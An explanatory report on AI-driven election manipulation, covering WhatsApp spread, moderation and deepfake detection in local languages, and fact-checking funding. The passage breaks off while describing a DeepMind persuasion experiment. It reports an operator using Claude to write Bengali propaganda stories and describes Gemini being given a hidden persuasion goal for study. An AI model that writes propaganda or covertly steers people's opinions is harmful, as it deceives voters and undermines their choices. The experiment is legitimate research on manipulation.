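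These laws also affect the statistics. Police can record an offence only if the law defines it, and victims are more likely to come forward if they expect help. A country that introduces a good law may therefore report a sudden rise in cases, while a country without such a law reports almost none. Police figures are a better guide to where victims can get help than to where victims live.

The consequences of fake sexual images could differ between countries more than the number of images does. Where a family or employer punishes a woman for the mere suggestion of sexual behaviour, proof that the picture is fake may come too late or make no difference. Van Damme notes that false and sexualised stories can deter women from entering politics. This can happen in any country, and a count of fakes doesn't include the women who decide not to stand because of what happened to somebody else.

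### Has AI changed the result of an election?

Sceptics argue that the evidence from 2024 should have ended predictions of elections decided by AI. Simon and Altay (2025) review that evidence in *Don't Panic (Yet)* and conclude that people have overestimated AI's influence on election outcomes. The large effects many had predicted did not happen, and traditional sources of influence mattered more. Stockwell, whose team at CETaS studied the 2024 British, French and European votes, also says there is no evidence that AI directly influenced results.

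This argument is serious because it fits how people vote. To change votes, a fake video has to reach voters, convince them and matter more to them than party loyalty, prices or a candidate's record. People who already dislike a politician are the most likely to share a damaging fake, and they would have voted against that politician anyway.

Some of the sceptics' evidence is becoming dated. Giorgos Verdi of the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told Euronews (2025) that the tools of 2024 were arguably "not ripe enough". Since then, the AI share in European fact-checks has roughly tripled and video generators have improved. *Brave New Ballot*, from IFES, an organisation that supports election authorities worldwide, argues that early findings of limited influence do not justify less vigilance, partly because synthetic content has become so widespread. The growth in synthetic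 content makes an effect more likely, but it does not show that one has occurred.

The best evidence about a real operation concerns how much propaganda AI helps to produce. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025; a different work from the interview study in Taiwan and India) examined DCWeekly.org, a propaganda site with ties to Russia that began using generative AI. The BBC and researchers at Clemson University had exposed the site in December 2023. According to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*, the study compared nearly 23,000 articles from before and after the change and found that output had doubled.

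In a survey experiment, Wack and colleagues then detected no loss of credibility among readers of the AI-assisted articles. AI had therefore doubled the supply of material without an apparent fall in the effect of each item. However, the survey did not measure how many people visited the site on their own or changed their votes, and a modest sample can miss a small loss of credibility. The result also comes from a single site that imitated an American news outlet. An operator working in a language that AI writes poorly might produce more articles, but of lower quality.

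Measuring an effect on votes is much harder. Suppose a fake moves half a percentage point of voters from one candidate to the other in an evenly divided electorate. To have an 80% chance of detecting that change at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need to randomly assign about 157,000 people to see the fake and another 157,000 not to see it. Few studies could approach that size. Finding no evidence of an effect therefore rules out large shifts much better than small ones, and a small shift can decide a close local race.

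AI can also harm an election without changing who wins. According to Poland Insight, CETaS research on the 2024 votes in Britain, France and the EU found that AI use had made it harder to tell truth from fiction and had incited harassment of candidates.

Another reply to the sceptics is that much of the careful research comes from countries with strong media. A fake that fails in Germany, where dozens of journalists can expose it within hours, might succeed where nobody checks it. This is a good reason not to apply the British and European findings directly to Mali or Ecuador, but it is not evidence that fakes have an effect. The documented cases from Africa, South Asia and Latin America do not provide that evidence either.

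## Do messaging apps make AI manipulation spread further?

Studies of private WhatsApp groups have found little evidence that AI fakes are common there or spread unusually well. In the newest study, of India's 2024 election, about 1% of the images were AI-generated, and these were less likely than other images to be forwarded widely. But falsehoods of all kinds spread far on WhatsApp and are seldom followed by corrections. The app may therefore add to harm mainly by letting false beliefs last longer, not by exposing more people to AI content.

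### How messages move through WhatsApp

A WhatsApp message reaches new people only when somebody sends or forwards it, because private chats have no algorithm that recommends posts by strangers. A group lets one person reach all its members at once. A "community" joins several groups under the same administrators, and Rest of World says communities work more like announcement channels. WhatsApp's separate Channels feature provides public one-way feeds, which lack the end-to-end encryption of private chats and groups, so the company can read and moderate them.

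*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes how Indian parties used WhatsApp groups in the 2019 election. A party's state office sent a message to volunteers called "WhatsApp pramukhs", who each ran groups for the voters of a single polling booth. The message then passed to village groups and could reach tens of millions of people within hours. During the 2024 campaign, Rest of World and a Princeton University lab studied BJP-affiliated groups in Mandi, in northern India, for five months. Kiran Garimella of Rutgers University, who has worked on most of the research into private groups described below, told Rest of World that only the groups' creators know how far the network extends.

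AI does not provide a distribution network. In an essay on 78 election deepfakes, the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that distribution is the main bottleneck for influence operations, and that AI makes misinformation cheaper to produce but not to distribute. A party that already runs thousands of messaging groups can use AI to fill them, but it already had plenty of material without AI.

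WhatsApp began to restrict forwarding after false rumours on the app led to lynchings that killed dozens of people in India. From January 2019, a user could forward a message to at most five chats. Since April 2020, a message that has passed through a chain of at least five forwards, which WhatsApp labels "forwarded many times", can go to only one chat at a time.

A message can still reach a large audience under these limits. Suppose one person in each chat forwards it to five new chats. It reaches 5 chats at the first step, 25 at the second and 3,125 at the fifth, or 3,905 in total, before the stricter limit applies. After that, the number of new chats at each step stops growing unless several members of a group forward the message or one member does so repeatedly. Saving a video and uploading it as a new file also restarts the count.

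### What the company can do without reading messages

Facebook can scan a public post, compare it with known fakes, attach a label, show it to fewer people or delete every copy. All of this requires access to the content, but WhatsApp messages are readable only on users' phones. WhatsApp can still limit forwarding and ban accounts that send messages in bulk. It can also examine a message that a recipient reports, because reporting sends the company a copy.

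Engadget's *Mozilla urges WhatsApp to combat misinformation ahead of global elections* reports that the internet foundation Mozilla asked for further measures before the 2024 elections. It wanted the label changed to "Highly forwarded: please verify", a prompt to reflect before forwarding, and, around elections, limits on communities and on broadcasts to hundreds of people. These measures apply to true and false messages alike, so they would also slow accurate messages such as flood warnings.

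In *Can WhatsApp Benefit from Debunked Fact-Checked Stories to Reduce Misinformation?*, Reis, Melo and colleagues (2020) proposed a way for WhatsApp to keep its encryption and still flag content that fact-checkers had already debunked. A phone can check each picture itself by comparing the picture's digital fingerprint with a list of known fakes. The method would miss a new deepfake, and a government could press the company to add genuine pictures of a protest to the list.

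For now, administrators do most of the moderation in private groups, where they can delete messages and remove members. *One Style Does Not Regulate All* (2024) reports that eight administrators of private groups, a third of those in the study, named religious hate speech and propaganda among the most common and vicious problems they faced. Some in India suspected that right-wing political groups were the source. An administrator is often a student or someone related to the other members, and removing an uncle from the family group can strain relationships in a way that a platform's moderator doesn't have to worry about.

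### How researchers see inside private groups

Early studies mostly used public groups, which anyone with an invitation link can join. *Images and Misinformation in Political Groups* (Garimella and Eckles, 2020) found that about 13% of the images in such groups before India's 2019 election were known misinformation. Most of these were old pictures with false context, photoshopped images or memes. But people who join public political groups are unusually interested in politics, so the figure is weak evidence about family chats.

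Researchers can access private groups through data donation, in which users agree to share messages from groups they belong to. *WhatsApp Explorer* (Garimella and Chauchard, 2024) describes the tool behind most of this research. A field worker explains the study, and the participant scans a QR code, much as they would to open WhatsApp on a computer. The software then copies messages from the larger groups, removing names, phone numbers and email addresses and blurring faces during the upload. Field workers never see the messages, and participants are paid.

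The method leaves out one-to-one chats and small groups to protect privacy, so a cloned voice message asking a grandmother for money would not appear in the data. The researchers anonymise so much because other members of a donated group have not consented. Donors can also hold back groups that embarrass them, and these may contain more hate speech or propaganda than the groups they share.

### How much of the content was AI-made

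An early count found almost no AI content among the messages that spread most widely. In *Generative AI and Political Discourse*, Garimella examined more than 2,000 items labelled "forwarded many times" that about 400 users in rural India received between August and October 2023. Fewer than a dozen were AI-made. They included pictures of a futuristic railway station, passed off as a real one in the city of Ayodhya, and a video of a muscular monk making hateful remarks about Muslims. Garimella identified no AI-written text, but readers can rarely tell whether AI wrote a short Hindi message.

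*The hype versus the reality of generative AI in elections* (Chauchard and Garimella, 2026) provides the newest measurement, using data from March to July 2024. In the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, 3,547 people donated messages from about 6,500 groups, including 2.1 million images. The researchers randomly sampled a tenth of the images, then used one AI model to flag possible AI-generated images and a second to check them. People then reviewed the 3,158 that remained.

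This process identified 0.7% of the images as AI-made. After correcting for images the first model missed, the researchers estimated a share of about 1.1%, with a plausible range of 0.9% to 1.8%. The correction is uncertain because the model's detection rate varied widely by generator. In tests, it caught 98% of images from Stable Diffusion XL but only 49% from the more realistic FLUX.1, so the count was most likely to miss the images that could best fool a viewer.

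About two-thirds of the AI images were social, such as greetings and devotional pictures, and only 3.7% were explicitly political. If the missed AI images had the same mix, about four in every 10,000 images in these groups were both political and AI-made. Of the AI images that took a party's side, 84% favoured the BJP, but there were only about 45 such images.

AI images were also less likely than other images to be labeled "forwarded many times." Chauchard and Garimella suggest that people distrust their glossy look. If so, the gap may shrink as generators become more realistic. The study measured images, not videos or voice messages, and its data predate the tools used to make videos of invented voters in Bangladesh. The share of BOOM's fact-checks that involved AI more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, so the 1% figure is probably too low for Indian groups today.

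### Which messages travel furthest

Harmful WhatsApp messages spread further than others in Uttar Pradesh. *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp* (Liu, Rahimian and Garimella, 2025) used more than 5 million messages that 3,500 users donated from 5,953 groups. A professional fact-checker reviewed 2,019 pieces of content labelled "forwarded many times". These included 401 instances of misinformation, 111 of hate speech and 116 of political propaganda.

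Liu and colleagues used software to recognise copies of the same item, even cropped ones, and record when each group received it. From these times, they inferred the item's likely path from group to group and estimated its breadth (how widely it branched) and depth (how many steps it travelled). Harmful messages scored higher on both. Most were videos and images, but format alone did not explain the difference. The researchers could not see who passed a message to whom, so both measures depend on their model of how messages spread. They also did not separate AI content from the rest.

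*A Hierarchical Network-Oriented Analysis of User Participation in Misinformation Spread on WhatsApp* (2021) found that, for at most 7% of users, misinformation made up at least a fifth of what they shared. The ten users who shared the most misinformation in a given week were less talkative than the most active users, but they were often the first to bring new content into the groups. Slowing those few accounts might reduce false content more than a limit on everyone would, if WhatsApp could identify them without reading their messages.

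Much of what spreads widely also repeats what was on television. Nemani and Garimella, in *Large-Scale Multimodal Content Analysis and Annotation with Vision-Language Models*, compared WhatsApp messages from 2024 with the prime-time shows of five Indian news anchors. Messages that matched a story from the shows were far more likely to go viral than other messages. Many were screenshots and short clips, which can give a message the channel's authority when it is shared in a village group. It is therefore more serious when a channel broadcasts a deepfake as news, as some Indian outlets did during the 2025 fighting with Pakistan.

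### Falsehoods that nobody corrects

*Global Patterns of Viral Content on WhatsApp* (Garimella, Cintaqia and colleagues, 2025) compared messages labeled "forwarded many times" in three countries. Local reviewers checked which messages contained misinformation and whether fact-checkers had already debunked it.

| | India | Indonesia | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donors | 31 Hindu men from one village | 74 university students | 75 people on a research contact list |
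| Viral messages | 604 | 177 | 610 |
| Messages with misinformation | 158 (26%) | 53 (30%) | 64 (10%) |
| Of these, already debunked | 60 | 17 | 20 |

The samples are too small and too different to rank the countries. The Colombian donors, for example, may have been unusually well educated and left-leaning. The kinds of misinformation also differed. Nearly half of it in the Indian village was anti-Muslim, while Indonesian students received a lot of false health advice, including a claim that raw papaya juice cures dengue fever.

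In all three countries, group members almost never challenged a false claim, and nobody posted a link to a fact-check, even though fact-checkers had already debunked 97 of the 275 false messages (35%). Reis and colleagues had also found that people in public groups in Brazil and India kept sharing images after fact-checkers had published corrections. Hiring more fact-checkers would not by itself solve this problem, because existing corrections were not reaching the groups.

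### Tiplines and the Deepfakes Analysis Unit

A tipline is a messaging-app number that people can send suspect content to for checking. It lets fact-checkers see messages from private groups without breaking encryption, because members choose to forward them. Brazil's Comprova project ran one during the 2018 election and received over 100,000 messages. Burgos, in *What 100,000 WhatsApp messages reveal about misinformation in Brazil*, describes the typical item as a real picture of electronic ballot boxes presented out of context as proof of fraud.

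India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit runs a tipline for audio and video that people suspect of being AI-made. The unit determines whether AI produced or altered a clip, while 12 partner media organisations check the claim the clip makes. Whoever submitted the clip receives the unit's assessment and any fact-checks from the partners.

The unit saw few complete deepfakes during the 2024 election, according to the World Economic Forum. Synthetic audio laid over real footage was more common, and many clips were cheapfakes. This suggests that counting AI images misses part of the problem, since a real video with a cloned voice contains no AI-made picture. The unit also reported misuse to ElevenLabs, a company that sells voice generation, which then banned a series of users. Unlike a reply to one worried viewer, a ban can stop the same account from making more fakes.

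Tipline submissions are a poor guide to how common AI fakes are. People send in what they already doubt, so a tipline may receive a clumsy fake hundreds of times and never receive one that convinces everyone. Submissions also don't show how many people saw a message. In *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections* (2025), researchers at Meedan, a non-profit that makes tipline software, used submitted claims that came without phone numbers or other personal details.

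A tipline's reply reaches far fewer people than the fake. The median group in the data Liu and colleagues used had 104 members. If one member sends a clip to a tipline, only that member receives the reply, and the other 103 see it only if that member posts it in the group. The three-country study suggests that people seldom do. Fact-checkers can publish their findings on a website or on television, but they have no list of the groups where the clip appeared.

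### What happened when people used WhatsApp less

Prevalence studies can't show whether WhatsApp changes what people believe, so researchers have paid randomly chosen users to change how they use it. *Does Reducing Exposure to Image and Video Content on Messaging Apps Reduce …* describes one such experiment, which New York University's CSMaP research centre ran with more than 700 people before Brazil's 2022 presidential election. For three weeks, the treatment group turned off automatic downloads of images, video and audio and avoided opening such files. After the election, participants saw four true and four false headlines and said which they had seen before and which they believed.

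The treatment group recalled fewer false rumours, by 0.38 of a standard deviation, which is enough to move a typical user from the 50th percentile to about the 35th. Recall of true news also fell, but by less. On average, the treatment group was no better at telling true headlines from false ones, and its political attitudes were no less polarised.

The average included users who changed in opposite directions. People who had been receiving political content on WhatsApp several times a day became better at spotting false rumours, while those who had rarely received any became worse. Perhaps light users lost some of the little news they had been getting. The result could also be due to chance, since the researchers say the study had low statistical power.

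They then ran a larger experiment before the 2024 elections in India, South Africa and Brazil, outlined in *Deactivation Experiments* (Ventura and Tucker, 2025). Of the 2,426 people who enrolled, 2,220 completed it. For four weeks, some participants avoided media files and others limited their use of WhatsApp to ten minutes a day. A comparison group changed its behaviour for only three days.

*Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections* reports that both treatments reduced participants' exposure to misinformation and uncivil political discussion, but also to political news. Neither treatment measurably changed the accuracy of their beliefs or their political attitudes. Participants reported feeling better, particularly those who spent the freed time offline.

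These experiments are good evidence that WhatsApp exposes people to falsehoods in three of the countries where concern about it is greatest. They also suggest that seeing fewer falsehoods on a phone does not quickly reduce false beliefs, perhaps because participants already held those beliefs or heard the same rumours from neighbours and television. But they tested rumours in general, not AI fakes, and measured averages over a few weeks. They could not detect the effect of a single fake in one closely contested constituency, or of a rumour that leads twenty people to attack a house.

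### What weaker encryption would cost

India's traceability rule is one attempt to make private messages easier to police. A government could go further and require apps to scan messages for AI fakes, but most of what a scanner flagged would be harmless. In a million images with the 1.1% AI share from Uttar Pradesh, a scanner that caught 90% of AI images and wrongly flagged 2% of the rest would flag 9,900 AI images and 19,780 ordinary ones. Only about 370 of the flagged images, or one in 80, would be both AI-made and political, and many of those would not deceive anyone.

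People who criticise their governments have the most to lose. *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp* (2025) tested phone numbers on a massive scale and found accounts in Myanmar, China and North Korea, where the app is officially banned and users risk severe penalties. Encryption hides what these users write, but the study showed that others can still find out that they have an account.

Encryption also doesn't protect users when a group member shows the conversation to the police. A Bangladeshi administrator in *One Style Does Not Regulate All* doubted that encryption would work under the country's strict digital law, and feared that the government would trace messages and accuse administrators. If users already feel this exposed, weakening encryption could silence critics well before it stopped many fakes.

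Garimella draws the same conclusion from the 2023 data and warns governments against using AI fakes to justify compromising encryption. The argument would be weaker if AI fakes became common in private groups and demonstrably led to violence. Even then, limits on forwarding and very large groups would be a better first step, because they slow mass distribution without letting anyone read private conversations.

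### Do TikTok and Facebook now matter more?

AI videos probably find most of their first viewers on public platforms. TikTok can show a clip to millions of people who have never heard of its maker, as it did with the invented voters in Brazil, while a newcomer on WhatsApp needs access to groups. Most of the early cases in Lupa's tracker came from Facebook, though its public posts are also easier to search than private groups.

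WhatsApp can help manipulation spread because people trust messages from those they know. Deutsche Welle's *Por que Whatsapp virou arma poderosa na campanha eleitoral* (2026), published during Brazil's last campaign, argues that a message from an acquaintance carries more weight than official advertising. Rumours can also cross political lines this way. *Lived Encryptions*, by Udupa and Wasserman, describes how claims of election fraud spread from right-leaning to left-leaning WhatsApp groups before Chile's 2022 constitutional referendum.

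Content also moves between platforms. Someone can download a TikTok video and send it to a family group chat, where it appears without TikTok's notice or the comments calling it fake. TikTok's public view count doesn't include views of that copy. To find out which platform exposes people to more AI manipulation, researchers would need the same users to donate both their TikTok viewing histories and data from their WhatsApp groups.

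## Does moderation work less well in local languages?

Moderation probably works less well in many local languages than in English, but nobody outside the platforms can say how large the gap is. Researchers have found that some moderation software has too little suitable text to learn from, and that some reviewers judge dialects they don't speak. Tools for detecting deepfakes have related weaknesses. It is much less clear how much extra harm AI manipulation does as a result.

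### From software to fact-check

A post on a large platform can go through four checks: a classifier, user reports, human review and fact-checking. A classifier is software that learns from posts people have labelled as breaking a rule or not, then scores new posts for how likely they are to break it. The platform can remove posts with very high scores at once and send doubtful ones to a person. If the classifier has learned from too few examples, its scores are unreliable. The platform must then either act only on very high scores, which leaves harmful posts online, or act on lower scores too, which removes harmless posts.

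Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur (2025), in *Content Moderation in the Global South*, studied moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua for the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights organisation. They found that the available text often differs from what people write online. Much of the Tamil comes from formal sources such as government documents and classical literature, but people online write Tamil as they speak it, often in Latin letters and mixed with English. Young Kenyans use Sheng, a form of Kiswahili whose vocabulary changes quickly. Users also disguise words, for example by putting spaces between Tamil characters or using a watermelon emoji to mean Palestine.

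More text alone would not solve the problem. For *Think Outside the Data*, Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) interviewed 22 AI experts who work on detecting harmful content in the same four languages. They conclude that companies' control of user data and low investment in less profitable markets make the shortage worse.

Software can find copies of a known fake picture by its digital fingerprint without understanding any language, so the language gap should be larger for text and speech than for copied images.

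Users can report posts that the software misses. Elswah and colleagues surveyed 562 people, and about 67% had done so. Tamil speakers were the most likely to say that platforms ignored their reports, while Kiswahili speakers had better results. Organised groups can also abuse the system by mass-reporting an account until the platform removes it.

Human reviewers, many of whom work for outsourcing companies, then judge the doubtful and reported posts. Moderators told the researchers that they had to handle 700 to 1,000 items a day. In an eight-hour shift with an hour's break, that leaves 25 to 36 seconds for each. A Tunisian moderator may have to judge a post in Gulf Arabic, and Kenyans review most Kiswahili content, including posts from Tanzania. Some moderators in the Tamil study did not know the original language of the posts and read them in English machine translation. One company's representative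 said it sometimes machine-translated Quechua posts into Spanish for review.

Even a reviewer who understands a post can act only if the rules cover it. Tamil speakers said that platforms left up caste-based harassment because the platforms' American rules did not list attacks based on caste. Former Quechua moderators described offensive terms that stayed online because they had no Spanish equivalent and so broke no clear rule.

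Where Meta still runs its fact-checking programme, partner organisations rate claims, and Facebook and Instagram label the posts and show them to fewer people. This works only if a fact-checker can read the post's language. Ryan counts active fact-checking projects in 70 languages, about 1% of the roughly 7,000 spoken, though the 70 probably include most of the largest.

### How large is the gap?

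The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to report how many moderators they have, and how accurate their automated systems are, for each official EU language. This requirement covers Spanish and Portuguese but not Kiswahili, Tamil, Quechua or Arabic. Elswah and colleagues describe many kinds of error in these four languages but give no error rate for any classifier and no number of moderators by language.

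The companies' own figures may also be too optimistic. According to the researchers, platforms rely on tests machine-translated from other languages. A classifier could recognise every translated English insult in such a test and still miss one that Kenyan teenagers recently invented.

The survey provides some numbers, though they measure users' experiences and not classifier errors.

| | Maghrebi Arabic | Kiswahili | Tamil | Quechua |
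|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speakers | About 100 million | About 80 million | About 80 million | About 10 million |
| Had content removed or restricted | 41% | 22% | 58% | 42% |
| Worried about removals | 62% | 50% | 78% | 69% |
| Worried about misinformation | 75% | 79% | 81% | 71% |

The respondents were frequent social media users, not a random sample, and some of the removals were probably correct. Still, scarce data cannot be the only cause, because all four languages are low-resource and Tamil speakers reported removals more than twice as often as Kiswahili speakers. Politics is another cause. North African users often linked removals to posts about the war in Gaza, and many Tamil speakers suspected attempts to silence them.

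A low removal rate can mean that moderation is accurate or that there is hardly any moderation. Some Quechua speakers posted in Quechua because platforms would have restricted the same message in Spanish. A propagandist could do the same, but the audience would be small.

JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform, moderates Kiswahili content mainly with people instead of software, and assigns them content from their own country. Users were largely satisfied, but JamiiForums has only three million of them, and the method may be too expensive for a platform as large as Facebook.

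### Deepfake detectors and poor recordings

A deepfake detector learns to recognise traces that AI tools leave in a file, such as unnatural patterns in the pixels or the sound. Platforms often compress uploaded videos, which destroys many of these traces, so a clip that people have saved and uploaded several times may have lost most of them. *MNW benchmark* (2025) therefore argues for testing detectors on material that resembles what circulates on social networks, including files altered to fool a detector.

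The human rights organisation WITNESS runs the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which sends suspect recordings from journalists and fact-checkers to forensic experts. The paper by anlen and Wojciak, in *TRIED*, draws on its cases from March 2023 to April 2025, including these:

| Material | What happened |
|---|---|
| Video of a politician in Ghana | Darker skin and heavy compression made detection harder |
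| Audio of Ghana's president | A detector wrongly flagged it as AI, and experts caught the mistake |
| Radio conversation from Sudan's civil war | Inconclusive, because radio sound differs from the training data |
| Video of a former chief minister in Myanmar | Online detectors wrongly flagged genuine footage as fake |
| A real photograph and a deepfake from Mexico | Public detectors disagreed, and one flagged the real photograph |

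The Mexican deepfake appeared to show President Andrés Manuel López Obrador with the drug lord El Chapo, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media*. Experts with better tools established which image was fake. They could not determine whether a leaked conversation between Nigerian public figures was fake because, WITNESS says, the recording was too compressed and had music in the background.

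Some of the errors come from training data. Experts told anlen and Wojciak that popular detectors were trained largely on white faces and were more likely to label other people's faces as fake. Many were also trained on English or Spanish speech and on videos of one person talking to the camera. *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) reports weaker results for Khmer, Libyan Arabic and even Bolivian Spanish. A detector trained on Spanish may therefore still perform poorly on some varieties of the language.

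Developers of audio detectors are moving towards models that work equally well in any language. But the expert who interprets the result may not know the language spoken, and so may not notice when the detector is wrong.

These are difficult cases that people sent in for help, so they show how detectors fail but not how often. Detectors struggle with poor recordings everywhere. Low resolution also caused the experts' tools to fail on a video of a Russian politician. Many detectors can examine only faces, so they can't assess footage of an explosion in any country. Errors linked to skin colour and language are more specific to the regions discussed here, and developers can reduce them. In one test cited by anlen and Wojciak, open-source detectors did poorly on real deepfakes at first but improved significantly after training on similar material.

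### Genuine recordings dismissed as fake

About a third of the cases that reach the rapid response force involve real recordings that someone has called AI-generated, according to WITNESS's *Public Comment to OSB on the Role of Generative AI in Elections* (2026). During Ghana's election, a vice-presidential candidate claimed that a recording of his own speech was doctored, but the experts concluded that it was genuine. Some of these claims are honest mistakes by viewers who confuse real footage with AI. As with tipline submissions, this proportion would not apply to all political videos.

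Proving that a recording is real is harder than proving that it is fake. A visible trace of AI can show that a recording is fake, but finding no traces doesn't show that it is real, because compression may have removed them. Suppose that half of 100 disputed clips are fake, and that a detector misses half of the fakes because the files are poor and wrongly flags 10% of the real clips. It will find nothing wrong with 25 fakes and 45 real clips. A clean result therefore raises the chance that a clip is real only from 50% to 64%, so a politician can still plausibly claim that a real clip is fake.

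Other evidence can help show whether a recording is real. A linguist who is a native Spanish speaker studied the grammar and speech rhythms in a recording of Bolivia's former president Evo Morales and helped confirm that it was authentic. Experts can also compare a disputed voice with verified recordings of the same person. Both methods are harder to use in a language with few available specialists, or for a local politician who has rarely been recorded. Van Damme's case studies and most counts of deepfakes miss the harm done when someone falsely calls a real recording fake, because there is no deepfake to count.

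### Does scarce data help or hinder propagandists?

Scarce data hampers both propagandists and moderators, the double asymmetry that Schroeder and colleagues describe. A model trained on little Bambara, one of Mali's main languages, may make factual or cultural mistakes that reveal an account is fake. But a classifier trained on equally little Bambara may miss local expressions of hatred or flag innocent posts as harmful.

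AI's mistakes in local languages hurt platforms more than propagandists. A platform has to judge every post in every language its users write, while a propagandist can choose the language and medium and needs only a supply of good messages. People can also correct an AI's mistakes much more easily when they produce messages than when they review millions of them.

Suppose a model writes a natural-sounding post in some language in 30% of attempts, and a classifier recognises 30% of manipulative posts in that language. If an operator has a local speaker who discards the bad drafts, the operator needs about 333 drafts to get 100 usable posts, and the classifier misses 70 of those posts. If better models raise both rates to 90%, the operator needs about 111 drafts, but the classifier misses only 10 of the 100 posts.

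On these invented figures, better models help the platform more than they help an operator who already has a local speaker. A foreign operator without one would gain more than an operator who has one, because bad drafts would no longer reveal the operation. The platform's gain also depends on whether it uses the better model in that language and how many harmless posts the model flags, while an operator can use a new model the day it is released.

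Tests so far suggest that this stage is still some way off in many African languages. Schroeder and colleagues cite evaluations showing large and uneven gaps between English and African languages in both classifying and generating text. They also cite a 2026 review by Hussen and colleagues that found continuing problems with scarce data, missing scripts, inadequate testing and tokenization, the way a model splits text into pieces before processing it. Companies may use models before the models are ready. Several language specialists were surprised to learn from Elswah and colleagues that platforms already use large language models to moderate Quechua.

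Models already write well enough for propaganda in some large languages outside the West. The operator in Gaibandha used Claude to write hundreds of Bengali stories, and wanted simple language, which is easier to generate well. In languages like Bengali, propagandists probably have the advantage until platforms use equally capable models for moderation. In the smallest languages, people will probably keep doing most of the writing and moderating for longer.

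Platforms can also catch a campaign without reading its posts. Hundreds of accounts that post at fixed intervals look suspicious in any language. This kind of detection depends less on having plenty of text in the local language, but it would miss a single popular account and the official party pages that posted unlabelled AI videos in India.

### Fact-checkers' money in late 2026

Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States in 2025 but still pays fact-checkers elsewhere. In the United States it now uses Community Notes, in which volunteers write short corrections that appear only if contributors who usually disagree with each other find them helpful. On 9 September 2026, Meta began testing the system in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America, but not in Brazil. The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026)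 reports that Meta hopes to eventually end the need for professional fact-checking in the test countries, but has not set a date.

During Meta's test of Community Notes in Latin America, the public cannot see the notes and the fact-checking programme continues (Loupia, 2026, *Meta teste les Community Notes en Amérique latine*). LatamChequea, a network of 47 fact-checking organisations, has asked Meta not to make the change permanent. So has the Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions. The Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* had already identified repressive states, some elections and conflicts as settings where notes could be dangerous. According to Meta's *Community Notes PAO*, the company will still remove falsehoods likely to contribute directly to imminent violence or to interfere with political processes.

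Small languages could do particularly badly under such a system. After a year and a half, Meta had more than 1.4 million American contributors and just over 50,000 notes, according to company figures examined in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026). At that rate of about one note for every 28 contributors, 2,000 people writing in Quechua would produce about 70 notes in 18 months, and fewer if the group was too small to include people who usually disagree.

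Fact-checkers have also lost aid money. The closure of the US aid agency, USAID, in 2025 reduced spending on media in Africa, Asia and Latin America, according to Poynter's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026). Angie Holan, director of the International Fact-Checking Network, told VERA Files that the sudden end of this money had "a big effect on fact-checkers" (*Global fact-checkers soldier on despite funding cuts*). PressOne.PH's *State of the Fact-Checkers* reports that Meta's share of the average organisation's income fell from 45.5% to 34.3% in 2025, and that grants became the largest source. Losing the rest of Meta's money would therefore cut an average organisation's income by about a third.

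Few fact-checking projects have closed so far. Ryan found that Africa, Asia, Europe and the Americas each lost only a handful in 2025. But Africa started with about half as many as Europe, so the same number of closures removes about twice the share of its projects. A project can also stay open while dismissing most of its staff.

Other donors have replaced some of the money. The International Fund for Public Interest Media made 48 new grants in 2025, which brought its total to 144 outlets in four regions, according to Sharing4Good's *New Data Shows Resilience of Newsrooms in the Global South*. These grants support newsrooms in general, and few outlets are likely to spend most of their grant on checking AI fakes.

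### Do platforms do any better in English?

Platforms also miss a lot in English. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, examined Instagram posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. Only 3% carried a Community Note, compared with 20.5% of the posts on X. The Rwandan network, which operated partly in English, also stayed active for months.

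Fact-check labels may now protect English speakers in the United States less than Spanish speakers in Colombia, where Meta's professional fact-checking partners still work. Meta told Mantzarlis that volunteers' Community Notes now label twice as many American posts a day as fact-checkers did. But volunteers often choose different posts. In *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians*, Mantzarlis (2026) found that their notes were not always fact-checks during the November 2026 congressional elections, the first national vote since the notes replaced fact-checkers.

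This objection weakens the idea that English speakers get good moderation, but it doesn't rule out a language gap, because a system can fail often in English and even more often in Kiswahili. English still has the most training text, and platforms usually start from English when they develop their rules and tests.

A platform could measure the gap by giving independent researchers a random sample of posts in each language, including those it took no action on. Native speakers who know the local context would judge which posts broke the rules. Comparing their judgements with the platform's decisions would show how many harmful posts it missed and how many harmless ones it removed. Van Damme asks platforms to publish some of the necessary data after every election, including what synthetic media they detected and how long they took to act.

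Error rates would still not show whether speakers of some languages are harmed more than others. A platform that removes 60% of fakes after two days may protect people less than one that removes 45% within an hour, because most viewers may see a fake on its first day. Researchers would therefore need to know how many people saw each post before the platform acted, and whether they believed it. The best test would come from a platform that hired more reviewers for some languages before others. If false beliefs then fell only among speakers of the languages that got more reviewers first, better moderation would be the likely reason.

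## Are people in some countries easier for an AI to manipulate?

Nobody has shown that AI manipulates people in one country more easily than people in another. The best comparison so far is the Google DeepMind experiment in Britain, the United States and India, in which Indian participants differed from the others on almost every measure. But the researchers compared how often people in each country changed their minds or committed money, not how much the AI added to those rates. Indian participants may have been more willing to commit money even without talking to an AI.

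A real difference would matter, because the same number of conversations would then do more harm in one country than in another.

### How the experiment worked

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro, covering public policy, personal finance and health. They recruited 10,101 people through crowd-working websites, which pay people to do small online tasks: 3,590 in Britain, 3,749 in the United States and 2,762 in India. DeepMind had already used some of the results in its safety report on the model.

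Each participant first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned about a third of participants to each of three conditions:

- Cards: the participant turned over cards with short arguments that favoured one option, and no AI was involved.
- Non-explicit steering: Gemini had a hidden goal of winning the participant over to one option, but also had instructions not to deceive or invent information.
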